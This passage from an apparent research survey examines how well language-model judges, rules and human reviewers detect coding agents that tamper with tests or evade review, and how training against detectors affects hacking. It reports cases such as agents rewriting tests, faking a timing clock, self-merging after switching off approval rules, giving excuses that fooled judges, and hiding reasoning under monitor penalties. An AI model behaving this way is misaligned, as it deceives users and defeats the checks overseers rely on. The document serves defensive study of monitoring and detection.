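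Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them and worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated that way. Agents could still cheat by redefining equality or writing code that recognised a test. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The option to stop and ask for a person, described earlier, reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 without such a large drop in ordinary tasks solved. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

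#### What the judges missed

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 judge the logs of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the 193 LiveCodeBench runs. On the 2,371 SWE-bench runs, which involve large code bases, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

In many of the runs the judge missed, the agent gave a plausible excuse. In one, the task was to make Django's MySQL code use the option name `database` instead of the outdated name `db`. The altered test required the outdated option to take precedence when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and called it "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, and overlooked that preferring the old name contradicted the task.

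The judge's instructions included a warning that an agent might use backward compatibility as an excuse, but this general warning was evidently not enough in this case. A more specific instruction might be to state the behaviour the task requires before reading the agent's explanation, and then check the code against that behaviour. The researchers did not test this.

Some of the misses may be less serious than they appear. The quality check confirmed that the developers' fix failed the altered test, but not that the written issue clearly ruled out the altered behaviour, so an agent given a vague issue could have followed the test honestly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the agent in the Django example invented its excuse or misunderstood the task. Every run in this sample had passed, so the results do not measure how well the judges detect failed attempts.

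#### Why the flag rate on ordinary tasks is an upper bound

To look for false alarms, Zhong and colleagues gave the same judges 2,300 passing runs from ordinary SWE-bench tasks and 550 from LiveCodeBench. The tests were correct, so an agent could pass them honestly. Agents can also cheat on ordinary tasks, so a flag was not necessarily a false alarm. The researchers examined some of the flagged runs by hand and found that most did contain cheating, such as edited tests or code written for a particular test.

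With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of runs that the judge flags is

flag rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

The flag rate is a weighted average of the rate at which the judge flags cheating runs and the rate at which it flags innocent ones, which is the false positive rate. As long as the judge flags cheating runs at least as often as innocent ones, the flag rate cannot be lower than the false positive rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge flags 5% of ordinary runs, that 4% of them contain cheating, and that the judge catches 60% of that cheating. Then 2.4% of all runs are correctly flagged and 2.6% are wrongly flagged. Since 96% of the runs are innocent, the false positive rate is about 2.7%. Calculating the real false positive rate would require someone to label a random sample of the runs, including some that the judge did not flag.

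### TRACE: comparing logs in groups

*ImpossibleBench* covers a few ways of passing a faulty test. TRACE, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, covers 54 categories of reward hack, from deleted tests to padded documentation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its 517 synthetic logs, 268 with a hack and 249 without, and engineers reviewed them. In some hacked logs, the user fails to notice the hack and accepts the work.

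The judges read logs either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2 had the best result, scoring 45% on single logs and 63% on groups. A group gives the judge examples of ordinary work for comparison. The judges were also better at naming the type of hack when more of the logs in the group contained no hack.

The judge's instructions may explain part of the gap, since they include "compare trajectories to identify outliers", which makes little sense with only one log. Judging logs in groups also requires suitable comparison runs. These should be easy to find in training, where a model often attempts the same task many times, but a developer who asks an agent to fix one bug usually has only one run.

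#### Why 63% is not recall

The paper calls its score the "detection rate" and sometimes describes it as the share of hacks that a judge found. But it defines the score as macro F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the hacked logs and one for finding the innocent logs, so both misses and false alarms lower it. The same macro F1 can come from very different judges, as these calculations for the benchmark's 268 hacked and 249 innocent logs show:

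| Imaginary judge | Recall | False positive rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags a log | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Flags at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Very cautious | 35% | 0% | 63% |
| Flags freely | 63% | 37% | 63% |

We therefore cannot tell from a score of 63% how many hacks a judge caught. The best score on single logs, 45%, is lower than random guessing would achieve with this mix of logs. A judge can score this low even if its alarms are all correct, because it misses most hacks when it rarely raises an alarm. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but very low recall, and its score rose by 34 percentage points when it received logs in groups of ten.

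#### What helped the judges and what misled them

Once the judges had detected a hack, they were much better at naming mechanical kinds, such as edited tests, than kinds that required understanding the task's purpose. Test tampering is therefore probably among the easier parts of this benchmark, and the overall score may understate how well the judges detect it.

The researchers read 34 randomly chosen logs for each judge. When a judge was right, it usually quoted the relevant code and worked out its consequences, noting for example that a test would always pass because it compared identical values. This supports asking judges for evidence, although obvious hacks may be easier to quote.

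When judges missed a hack, they often relied on the user's acceptance of the work or on the agent's openness about a shortcut. Acceptance counts as permission only if the user understood what the edit did, so a judge should check what the agent had told the user before the user accepted the work. Judges also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more direct definition.

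### METR's judges on real runs

METR built its MALT dataset in 2025 to check the judges it uses when evaluating models. The dataset contains 10,919 logs of software and research tasks, including 103 runs in which models hacked the task without being told to. METR tested its judges on runs that people had reviewed. The judge read each log in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. Its instructions listed rewritten tests as cheating but excluded added tests, which avoids one source of false alarms.

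The best judge, GPT-5, reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking. The best recall was 87% at a false positive rate of 5%, which METR chose because its staff could review about that many runs. With 103 examples, a 95% confidence interval for that recall is roughly 79% to 92%. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge made little difference, presumably because a reward hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands. This comparison is weak, though, because few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning.

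METR found many of the hacks by searching for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". The dataset therefore probably lacks subtle cases, and the measured recall may be higher than it would be in ordinary use. The judges still missed some obvious hacks. In one run, the agent was asked to make a program faster, but it replaced the clock so that the scoring program measured a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

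In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR found that the number of hacks was consistent with the error rates from MALT, but other methods revealed a few obvious hacks that its judges had missed. The METR error rates cited earlier from Gabor and colleagues are similar.

In a later evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR screened 385 runs with a judge based on GPT-5. The judge flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as reward hacks. The other 13 were false alarms, a false positive rate of 3.5% (13 of 371) if the judge missed no hacks. At a similar threshold, the same judge caught 95% of known hacks by earlier models. Its recall on the new runs is unknown because METR describes reviewing only the flagged ones.

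### Judges and agents in 2026

With newer agents, a judge's error in detecting cheating could change an evaluation's result far more than it would have a year earlier. METR measures task length by how long people take, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the 14 hacks as failures lowered the estimate from about 3.8 hours to 2.75. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

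*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) measured the error rates of four judges on 1,577 examples from a coding environment. Each judge returned only a whole number from 0 to 10, without first reasoning in writing. The researchers set a separate threshold for each judge, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%.

| Judge | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
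|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.909 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.884 | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.838 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.820 | 67.3% | 3.5% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash raised more than twice as many false alarms as intended, so its high recall can't be compared with the others'. Kimi K2.5's recall is about the same as that of METR's best judge in 2025, but the two results come from different data, so they don't show whether judges have improved. The quick, number-only format may also have reduced these judges' accuracy. It takes little enough compute to run on every attempt during training, but it gives a reviewer no evidence to check.

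Adding a second judge is a common precaution. In *FrogNano*, three models voted on each selected run and agreed 93% of the time. In the TRACE experiments, the three best judges agreed on 91% of logs, but repeated runs of the same judge agreed only 90% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is random variation.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, because models can share the same blind spots. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. But when people labelled a small set of runs without seeing the judges' answers, each judge matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 clear cases. Where the two judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases, and a vote between them would not have revealed the problem in the other five. *BAITBENCH* treats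 this set as a check on disagreements instead of a fair sample, so the judges are probably more accurate on typical runs.

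## Setting thresholds and estimating false alarms

Precision depends on the base rate, so a detector can look precise on a benchmark where cheating is common and then raise mostly false alarms on ordinary work, where cheating is rarer.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a team monitors *N* coding sessions and agents tamper in a share *b* of them. A detector with recall *r* flags *rbN* of the sessions with tampering. The other (1 − *b*)*N* sessions are innocent, and a detector with false positive rate *f* flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and gives the formula introduced at the start:

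precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies it to two imaginary detectors and 1,000 sessions, 20 of which (2%) contain tampering.

| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 0.8% |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 12 |
| False alarms | About 137 | About 8 |
| Precision | 12% | 60% |

The broad detector finds six more cases but raises about 135 more alarms, so a reviewer has to read more than 20 extra sessions for each extra case. At ten minutes per alarm, the broad detector needs about 26 hours of review and the narrow one a little over three.

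Precision depends as much on the base rate of tampering as on the choice of detector. If agents tampered in only 0.2% of sessions, the narrow detector's precision would fall to 13%. If they tampered in 20% of sessions, even the broad detector would reach 62% precision.

A team can also work backwards from the precision it needs. For at least half of the alarms to be real, *f* must be no higher than *rb*/(1 − *b*), which is about 1.2% for a recall of 60% and a base rate of 2%. At the same base rate, a false positive rate of 5%, a common target for language-model judges, would give a precision of only about 26%, even with the 87% recall of METR's best judge.

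The same threshold can produce very different false positive rates with different judges. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined public datasets on reward hacking and asked six language models for the probability that each response was a hack. At a 50% threshold, the false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. A team that changes its judge therefore has to set the threshold again.

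A detector's threshold has to be set on data like the data it will monitor. Among the models tested on all the datasets, the four strongest had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long tool-use logs than on the others. Those two datasets also differed in their tasks and types of hack, so log length may not be the cause.

### Rates per test and rates per session

The two false positive rates in the table are close to per-test rates. In the Java data from Milanese and colleagues, agents removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified and removed every check from 0.79%. The rate per session could be higher, because a session can modify many tests and one flagged test is enough to flag the session.

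If each innocent test has a 0.79% chance of raising an alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a change that modifies ten tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0079)¹⁰ ≈ 7.6%.

If every session modified ten tests, the narrow detector would raise about 75 false alarms in the 980 innocent sessions instead of eight, and its precision would drop from 60% to 14%. A rule that flagged every changed assertion would flag 78% of innocent sessions.

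These figures are too high if the flagged tests occur in clusters, as they did in the Java data. Suppose 100 changes each modify ten tests, and eight of the 1,000 tests lose every check. If each of the eight is in a different change, the detector flags 8% of the changes. If one change moved the checks of all eight into a helper method, the detector flags only 1%. The rate per test is 0.8% in both cases. A team should therefore measure the false positive rate on whole sessions, or on whatever unit its reviewers receive as one alarm.

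### How often agents weaken checks in real sessions

Few studies have looked for this behaviour outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the non-profit AI lab Transluce, used a language-model judge to search about 8,600 real coding sessions. More than half came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of agent logs that developers chose to publish. The rest came from Transluce's own work. *SWE-chat* warns that the developers in its dataset are early adopters and may not represent all users.

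Besides overstating success, the researchers studied "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. Claude Fable drafted detailed instructions for the judge from a description and annotated logs, and the researchers revised the draft by hand. Under these instructions, the judge has to find a check that applies to the agent's work, identify an act that weakened it, and look for evidence that the user knowingly allowed the act. The agent's opinion that the check was irrelevant does not count as an excuse.

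The judge, Claude Opus 5, also marked a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. The researchers tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of logs they had labelled by hand. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue for innocence as strongly as it could in each severe case and decide whether to overturn the judge's verdict. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

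| Monitor evasion | *SWE-chat* | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged | 4,990 | 3,671 |
| All flagged cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe cases | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The large gap between the two groups suggests that a base rate from one setting may not hold in another. The *SWE-chat* figure also depends heavily on one user, who had 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be about 1.1% of the same total. That user may have had so many because their projects had explicit review rules for agents to break, while many other sessions had no review process to evade.

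These percentages are flag rates and include the judge's mistakes. Solving the earlier formula for the flag rate gives an estimate of the true base rate:

*b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Transluce does not report the judge's recall or false positive rate, so any values for them in this formula are guesses. With a flag rate of 1.9% and a recall of 60%, the base rate would be 2.4% if the false positive rate were 0.5%, but 0.7% if it were 1.5%. The second model's review probably reduced false alarms among the severe cases, but it could not find cases the judge missed.

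#### Overlap with test tampering

Test tampering is only one part of monitor evasion. The judge's instructions list deleting or skipping tests, loosening assertions and running a narrower set of tests. They also list skipping a required code review, inventing a reviewer's approval and using `--no-verify`, which makes Git skip the project's automatic checks before a commit.

In one severe case, the agent waited for CI to pass, switched off the rule that required a person's approval, merged its own work and switched the rule back on. The agent evaded review, but this did not cause any test to pass on faulty code. In another session, an agent configured the type checker to ignore all the test files in two folders. This is closer to tampering, though type checking is separate from running the tests.

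The study does not report how many cases involved tests. The rate of test tampering could be well below 1.9%, because the severe category includes many other behaviors. It could also be higher, because weakening a test on an unmerged branch may count as non-severe. The worked example therefore uses 2% as a plausible illustration, not as an estimate of how often agents tamper with tests.

The researchers also had trouble deciding some of the cases that did involve tests. Agents often claimed that a skipped test was unrelated to their work or had already been failing, but they seldom checked, and the researchers usually couldn't tell from the logs whether the claim was true. Running the tests before the agent starts would resolve many of these cases.

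*FrogNano* reports a similar rate for its benchmark runs, but that rate covers reward hacking of all kinds. The 31 confirmed cases make up 1.2% of the runs, though a figure caption gives a rate of 3.07% for attempts without explaining the difference.

### Validating a detector

#### Sample the sessions that were not flagged

Reviewing only the alarms gives the precision but not the recall. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), which tested whether a file of written rules controls what coding agents do, shows how much such a review can miss. Dhuri used text searches to classify the agents' final messages and at first checked only the messages the searches flagged. A broader search of the others found 70 more candidates, of which Dhuri confirmed 68. The count of runs in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive action rose from 7 to 28, partly because the first search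 did not recognise the phrase "decision needed from a person".

A second search can have blind spots of its own, so a random sample is safer. In the worked example, the narrow detector leaves 980 sessions unflagged. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 of them at random and finds two cases of tampering. That suggests about ten missed cases among the 980, and a recall of 12 out of 22, or 55%. With only two cases found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 missed case to 35, so the recall could be anywhere from 26% to over 90%. Taking more of the sample from sessions that scored just below the threshold can narrow this range, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

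Treating unflagged sessions as innocent also distorts the false positive rate. METR's dataset contains 1,014 innocent runs that people had reviewed and 8,229 that METR only presumed to be innocent. METR estimates that about 6% of the presumed labels are wrong. If so, a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on the presumed runs, because it would flag the mislabeled ones. METR therefore tested its judges only on the reviewed runs.

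#### Keep each project on one side of the split

A detector trained and tested on the same project can learn patterns specific to that project instead of the signs of tampering. If the project regenerates its golden files every week, for example, the detector may learn to ignore edits to those files. It will then appear accurate in testing but may miss suspicious edits to golden files in other projects. All the sessions from a project should therefore go into either the training data or the test data, not both.

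Splitting the examples at random can put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Quan and colleagues found that several datasets pair the same prompt with an honest and a dishonest response, so they kept identical prompts together and, in some experiments, held back a whole dataset for testing. A team that will use a detector in only one project can instead train it on older sessions and test it on newer ones.

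#### Include innocent edits that look like tampering

A test set is too easy if every dishonest session edits a test and no honest one does. Each case of tampering needs a matching legitimate edit, preferably of the same kind and size and from the same project. Runs B and C are such a pair. A detector that gives both runs the same score has not solved the problem, however well it does on other examples.

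The matching edits should include changes that the agent did not make. In the runs that *FrogNano* examined, about 200 of 220 patches for the documentation tool Sphinx contained the same changes to build and test settings, which came from the benchmark's container setup. A detector that compared the final files with the original repository would have attributed these changes to the agent in nearly every Sphinx run. The starting snapshot should be taken once the environment is ready, just before the agent begins.

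Matched edits show which innocent changes a detector wrongly flags, but they are harder to classify than average edits, so the false positive rate for ordinary use should come from a random sample of ordinary sessions.

#### Put an upper bound on a rate of zero

Sometimes a detector raises no false alarms during testing. If its real false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent innocent sessions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

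*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A detector that raises no false alarms in 300 sessions without tampering could therefore still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, a detector with 60% recall would have a precision of only 55% in the worked example. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such sessions with no false alarms.

The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a checker that looks for rule violations in pull requests raised no false alarms in 75 runs on correct changes. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 3.9%. But they covered only five pull requests, and the checker could easily behave the same way each time it examines the same change. If only the five pull requests are independent, the upper bound is 45%.

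Dhuri's study has the same limitation. In 504 steps by four coding agents, the new version of a project never passed its own tests while failing the original ones. The upper bound on how often this happens is 0.6% if all the steps are independent, but 14% if only the 20 small projects are independent of each other.

### Combining cheap checks, a judge and human review

Running the simplest checks first leaves fewer sessions for a language model or a person to read. A program can compare the tests and settings in every session, a language model can read the sessions that the program selects, and a person can review what the model still considers suspicious. In Dhuri's data, the number of steps selected depends heavily on the first check. The tasks asked for new tests, and a check for any edit to a test file would have selected 445 of the 504 steps (88%). A narrower screen selected 45 steps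 (9%), all because the agent had removed assertion lines from existing test files. No step added a skip marker.

Every stage must flag a case of tampering before anyone acts on it, so adding a stage can lower recall but never raise it. An added stage also lowers the number of false alarms, ideally by much more. Anthropic measured both effects for a feature that decides whether its coding agent may act without asking the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first stage that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, the model considers it again, reasoning in writing before it decides.

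| | False positives on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real actions that went too far |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the correct alarms. If 2% of actions went too far, it would raise precision from 18% to 81%. The miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate because it is based on only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false positive rate is per tool call, so, as with per-test rates, the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a session, reaching 33% after 100 independent calls.

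In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. A judge of test edits could make the same mistake with "get the tests passing", so its instructions should require it to check whether the user permitted the particular edit.

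Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations or the tool output. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from influencing the classifier's decision with them. Leaving out the tool output would not suit the detection of test tampering, because it contains the test results, and without them a judge cannot tell whether a test failed before the agent edited it. A tampering judge could receive the recorded test results but not the agent's explanations.

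A similar arrangement could make the broad detector in the worked example usable. Suppose a judge reads its 155 alarms, keeps 85% of the correct ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. A person would then have about 22 sessions to review, 15 of which involve tampering. The narrow detector also left about 20 to review but found only 12 cases. These rates are invented. A team would have to measure the judge on sessions the broad detector has flagged, because those sessions look more suspicious than average and the judge may make many more mistakes on them than on a random sample.

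In *FrogNano*, the judge reviewed only the 546 runs that search rules selected, so its results cannot show how much hacking the other 1,953 contained. Sending a small random sample of the sessions that the first check dismisses straight to a person gives a continuing estimate of what that check misses.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, and that people stop paying close attention when there are many. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's classifier led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. A model graded the harm, but only in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so the comparison leaves out any harm those systems missed. Reviewers who receive a few well-documented alarms will probably do better than users who have to approve every command.

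### When to block, warn or only log

The response to an alarm should depend on how likely it is to be right and what each mistake would cost. If *q* is the chance that an alarm is correct, *F* the cost of blocking honest work and *M* the cost of letting tampering through, blocking is worthwhile when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongly blocked merge wastes one hour and an undetected case of tampering wastes ten, blocking saves time on average when more than 9% of alarms are correct. By this rule, even the broad detector, with a precision of 12%, could block merges. But the calculation leaves out how developers react to false alarms. If seven out of eight blocks are mistaken, they will probably start approving blocked merges without looking.

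Changes to test files are so common that they are only worth logging, mainly so a reviewer can find them later. A loosened assertion warrants a warning that shows the old and new versions side by side. Blocking is easier to justify when the original test fails an assertion on the finished code and the judge finds nothing in the task that calls for the new behaviour. The agent or the user can then lift the block by restoring the test or getting a person to approve the change.

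The best time to block a test edit is usually at the merge. Test edits are easy to undo before then, and in run C the agent has to edit a test to finish its work. Blocking during the session makes more sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the merge rules on the hosting service.

A false alarm is also less disruptive if the agent can continue. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

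### What the published false positive rates measure

Nobody appears to have published a false positive rate measured on test edits from real projects, with each edit labelled by a person as tampering or legitimate. The closest results each meet only some of these conditions.

| Source | What it measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | False positives on real tool calls | File edits inside the project skip the classifier |
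| METR | False positives on runs that people had reviewed | The runs come from evaluation tasks and cover misconduct of many kinds |
| Jiang and colleagues | False positives for edits to a test file | The edits come from contest problems, and a model supplied most of the labels |
| *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* | Detection scores on logs that engineers had reviewed | A language model wrote the logs |
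| Milanese and colleagues | How often real test edits show signs of weakening | Nobody labelled the edits as tampering or legitimate |
| Transluce | How often a judge flagged real sessions | The study gives no error rates for the judge |

Anthropic's 0.4% figure comes from real work, but it would not include ordinary test edits. The feature lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that users can review those edits through version control.

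*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) brings together 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 projects, including the users' requests and the agents' tool calls. Reviewers could get a better measurement by labeling a random sample of the test edits in such sessions without seeing the detector's output. If the sample included 1,000 independent legitimate edits and the detector flagged eight of them, its estimated false positive rate would be 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 1.6%.

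Measuring recall would take many more sessions, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 cases of tampering at a base rate of 2%. Users' complaints could help find more cases, but they would over-represent tampering obvious enough for the user to notice.

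## When agents know of the detector or are trained against it

Most of the error rates so far describe agents that were not responding to the detector. An agent might suspect someone is testing it and behave better than it would in ordinary work. It might know the detector's rules, perhaps because the project stores them in the repository. Or its developers might train it with the detector's score as a penalty, which makes low-scoring attempts more likely, honest or not. Suspicion mainly affects how often an agent tampers during a test, while training can also change what the tampering looks like. Researchers have measured the effects of training much more thoroughly than those of suspicion or knowledge of the rules.

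### Suspecting a test

If agents behave better when they suspect they are being evaluated, benchmarks will underestimate how often they tamper in ordinary work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each audit, a second model gave Sonnet a debugging task with a test that Sonnet could not honestly make pass, and told it not to modify the tests.

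To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the log of an audit beside the log of a real coding session and asked which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge got wrong, and 50% would mean the judge was guessing. Giving the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and code bases raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

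This is only mild evidence that artificial settings do not hide much tampering, because the judge could still identify most of the audits. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is in a test or in real use. In the same audits, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked slightly more often when the setting was realistic, but the error bars were wide.

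The 25 real sessions also all came from one researcher's own work, so the judge may have guessed that the session with the higher stakes was the test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses the same measure on audits that continue from real sessions. Ten of its 30 comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone does not identify the audit.

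An agent's remarks are a poor guide to what it suspects. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but treats its count as a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without writing so. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. Agents that voiced suspicion that the task was testing their honesty did not cheat less often. This does not show that suspicion has no effect, because the most obvious opportunities may have produced both more suspicion and more cheating.

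Training can produce a model that behaves differently when monitored, at least if researchers first give it suitable goals. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a model with such goals and then trained it to follow company policies. The gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95, depending on the task. A control model without the implanted goals mostly did not develop a gap. None of the tasks involved test tampering.

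### Knowing the rules

No published experiment appears to have given a coding agent the rules of a tampering detector and measured the effect. The closest evidence comes from telling agents what counts as cheating, but not how someone will check for it.

Such instructions usually help, but by varying amounts. The strict wording in *ImpossibleBench* nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on small problems. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that drew attention to valid methods reduced reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.6 by only 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.6 to 10.6), and even this effect is uncertain because a separate significance test gave a p-value of 0.087. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work. These reminders could substantially reduce cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit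 its own work.

Many agents that cheat seem to know what they are doing. In 291 (43%) of the 681 runs that both judges in *BAITBENCH* labelled as reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In one run described by Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next command. An agent's stated intention to follow a rule is therefore weak evidence that it followed it.

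Telling agents that test edits need permission probably carries little risk, since it reveals the rule but not how it is enforced. The effect of disclosing a detector's features and thresholds is unknown, so keeping its settings outside the repository is a sensible precaution until someone measures that effect. Even then, an agent could learn some of the detector's rules from the reasons it receives when the detector blocks a merge.

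### Penalising visible reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. Subtracting a detector's score from the reward should therefore discourage tampering, but tampering that the detector misses still earns a high reward and becomes more likely.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave an early warning about training against a monitor. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* summarises their result as showing that penalising reward hacking found in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can lead the model to obscure its reasoning. The hacking then continues, and developers have lost a useful way to notice it.

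*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar result. Adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward made hacking grow more slowly than under the task reward alone, but the model still learned to hack, and its reasoning stopped revealing it. Rewarding the model instead for reasoning that was informative about its final answer prevented hacking and kept the monitor accurate.

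*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites later work suggesting that penalties can make a model's reasoning less revealing even when they are based only on its output.

### A benchmark of training interventions

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared several ways of using a detector during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution replace the tests. With no countermeasure, the trained model exploited the loophole in 79% of its answers on a separate set of problems. They then tried penalising attempts that a detector flagged, or removing them from the training data.

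Penalties worked better than removal. Hacking rose above 20% in only one run with penalties, compared with four runs with removal. A penalty based on the model's internal states prevented hacking in all three of its runs. However, in the runs where hacking took hold, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. There were too few of these runs to show that the model had learned to exploit the detector's errors.

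*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a larger study by the same researchers, had less encouraging results. It repeated each experiment ten times and trained for twice as long. Most runs still ended in hacking when an internal-state detector or a language-model judge determined the penalty. The main internal-state detector was trained on other kinds of data, whereas the 2025 version was trained on examples of the loophole itself. A detector trained on such examples again suppressed hacking, but its runs used an easier set of problems, and easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. With no detector, all runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set.

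A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. The researchers simulated imperfect detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real detector tends to repeat its mistakes, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't. With the simulated 90% detector, honest attempts still earned more on average than cheating ones (about 1.25 versus 0.8).

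GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B scored similarly as judges before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, while the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%.

A larger penalty suppressed hacking more effectively but could also stop the model from learning the task. In the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost no correct answers. No intervention fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

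### HACKTRACE: a word-based detector fails

Jiang and colleagues also used their detectors as penalties in training Qwen3-8B, at first for 120 steps. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing them, minus the detector's score times a penalty weight. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions involved cheating, and the model passed honestly in only 5% to 8% of its attempts.

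The table shows the share of passing solutions that cheated on problems outside the training set, with a penalty weight of 10.

| Evidence used for the penalty | Steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states of the model | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 22 features of the final code and tests | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 7 features of the solution, mainly copied test values | 10.5% | 4.7% |
| Words in the final files | 4.7% | 19.8% |

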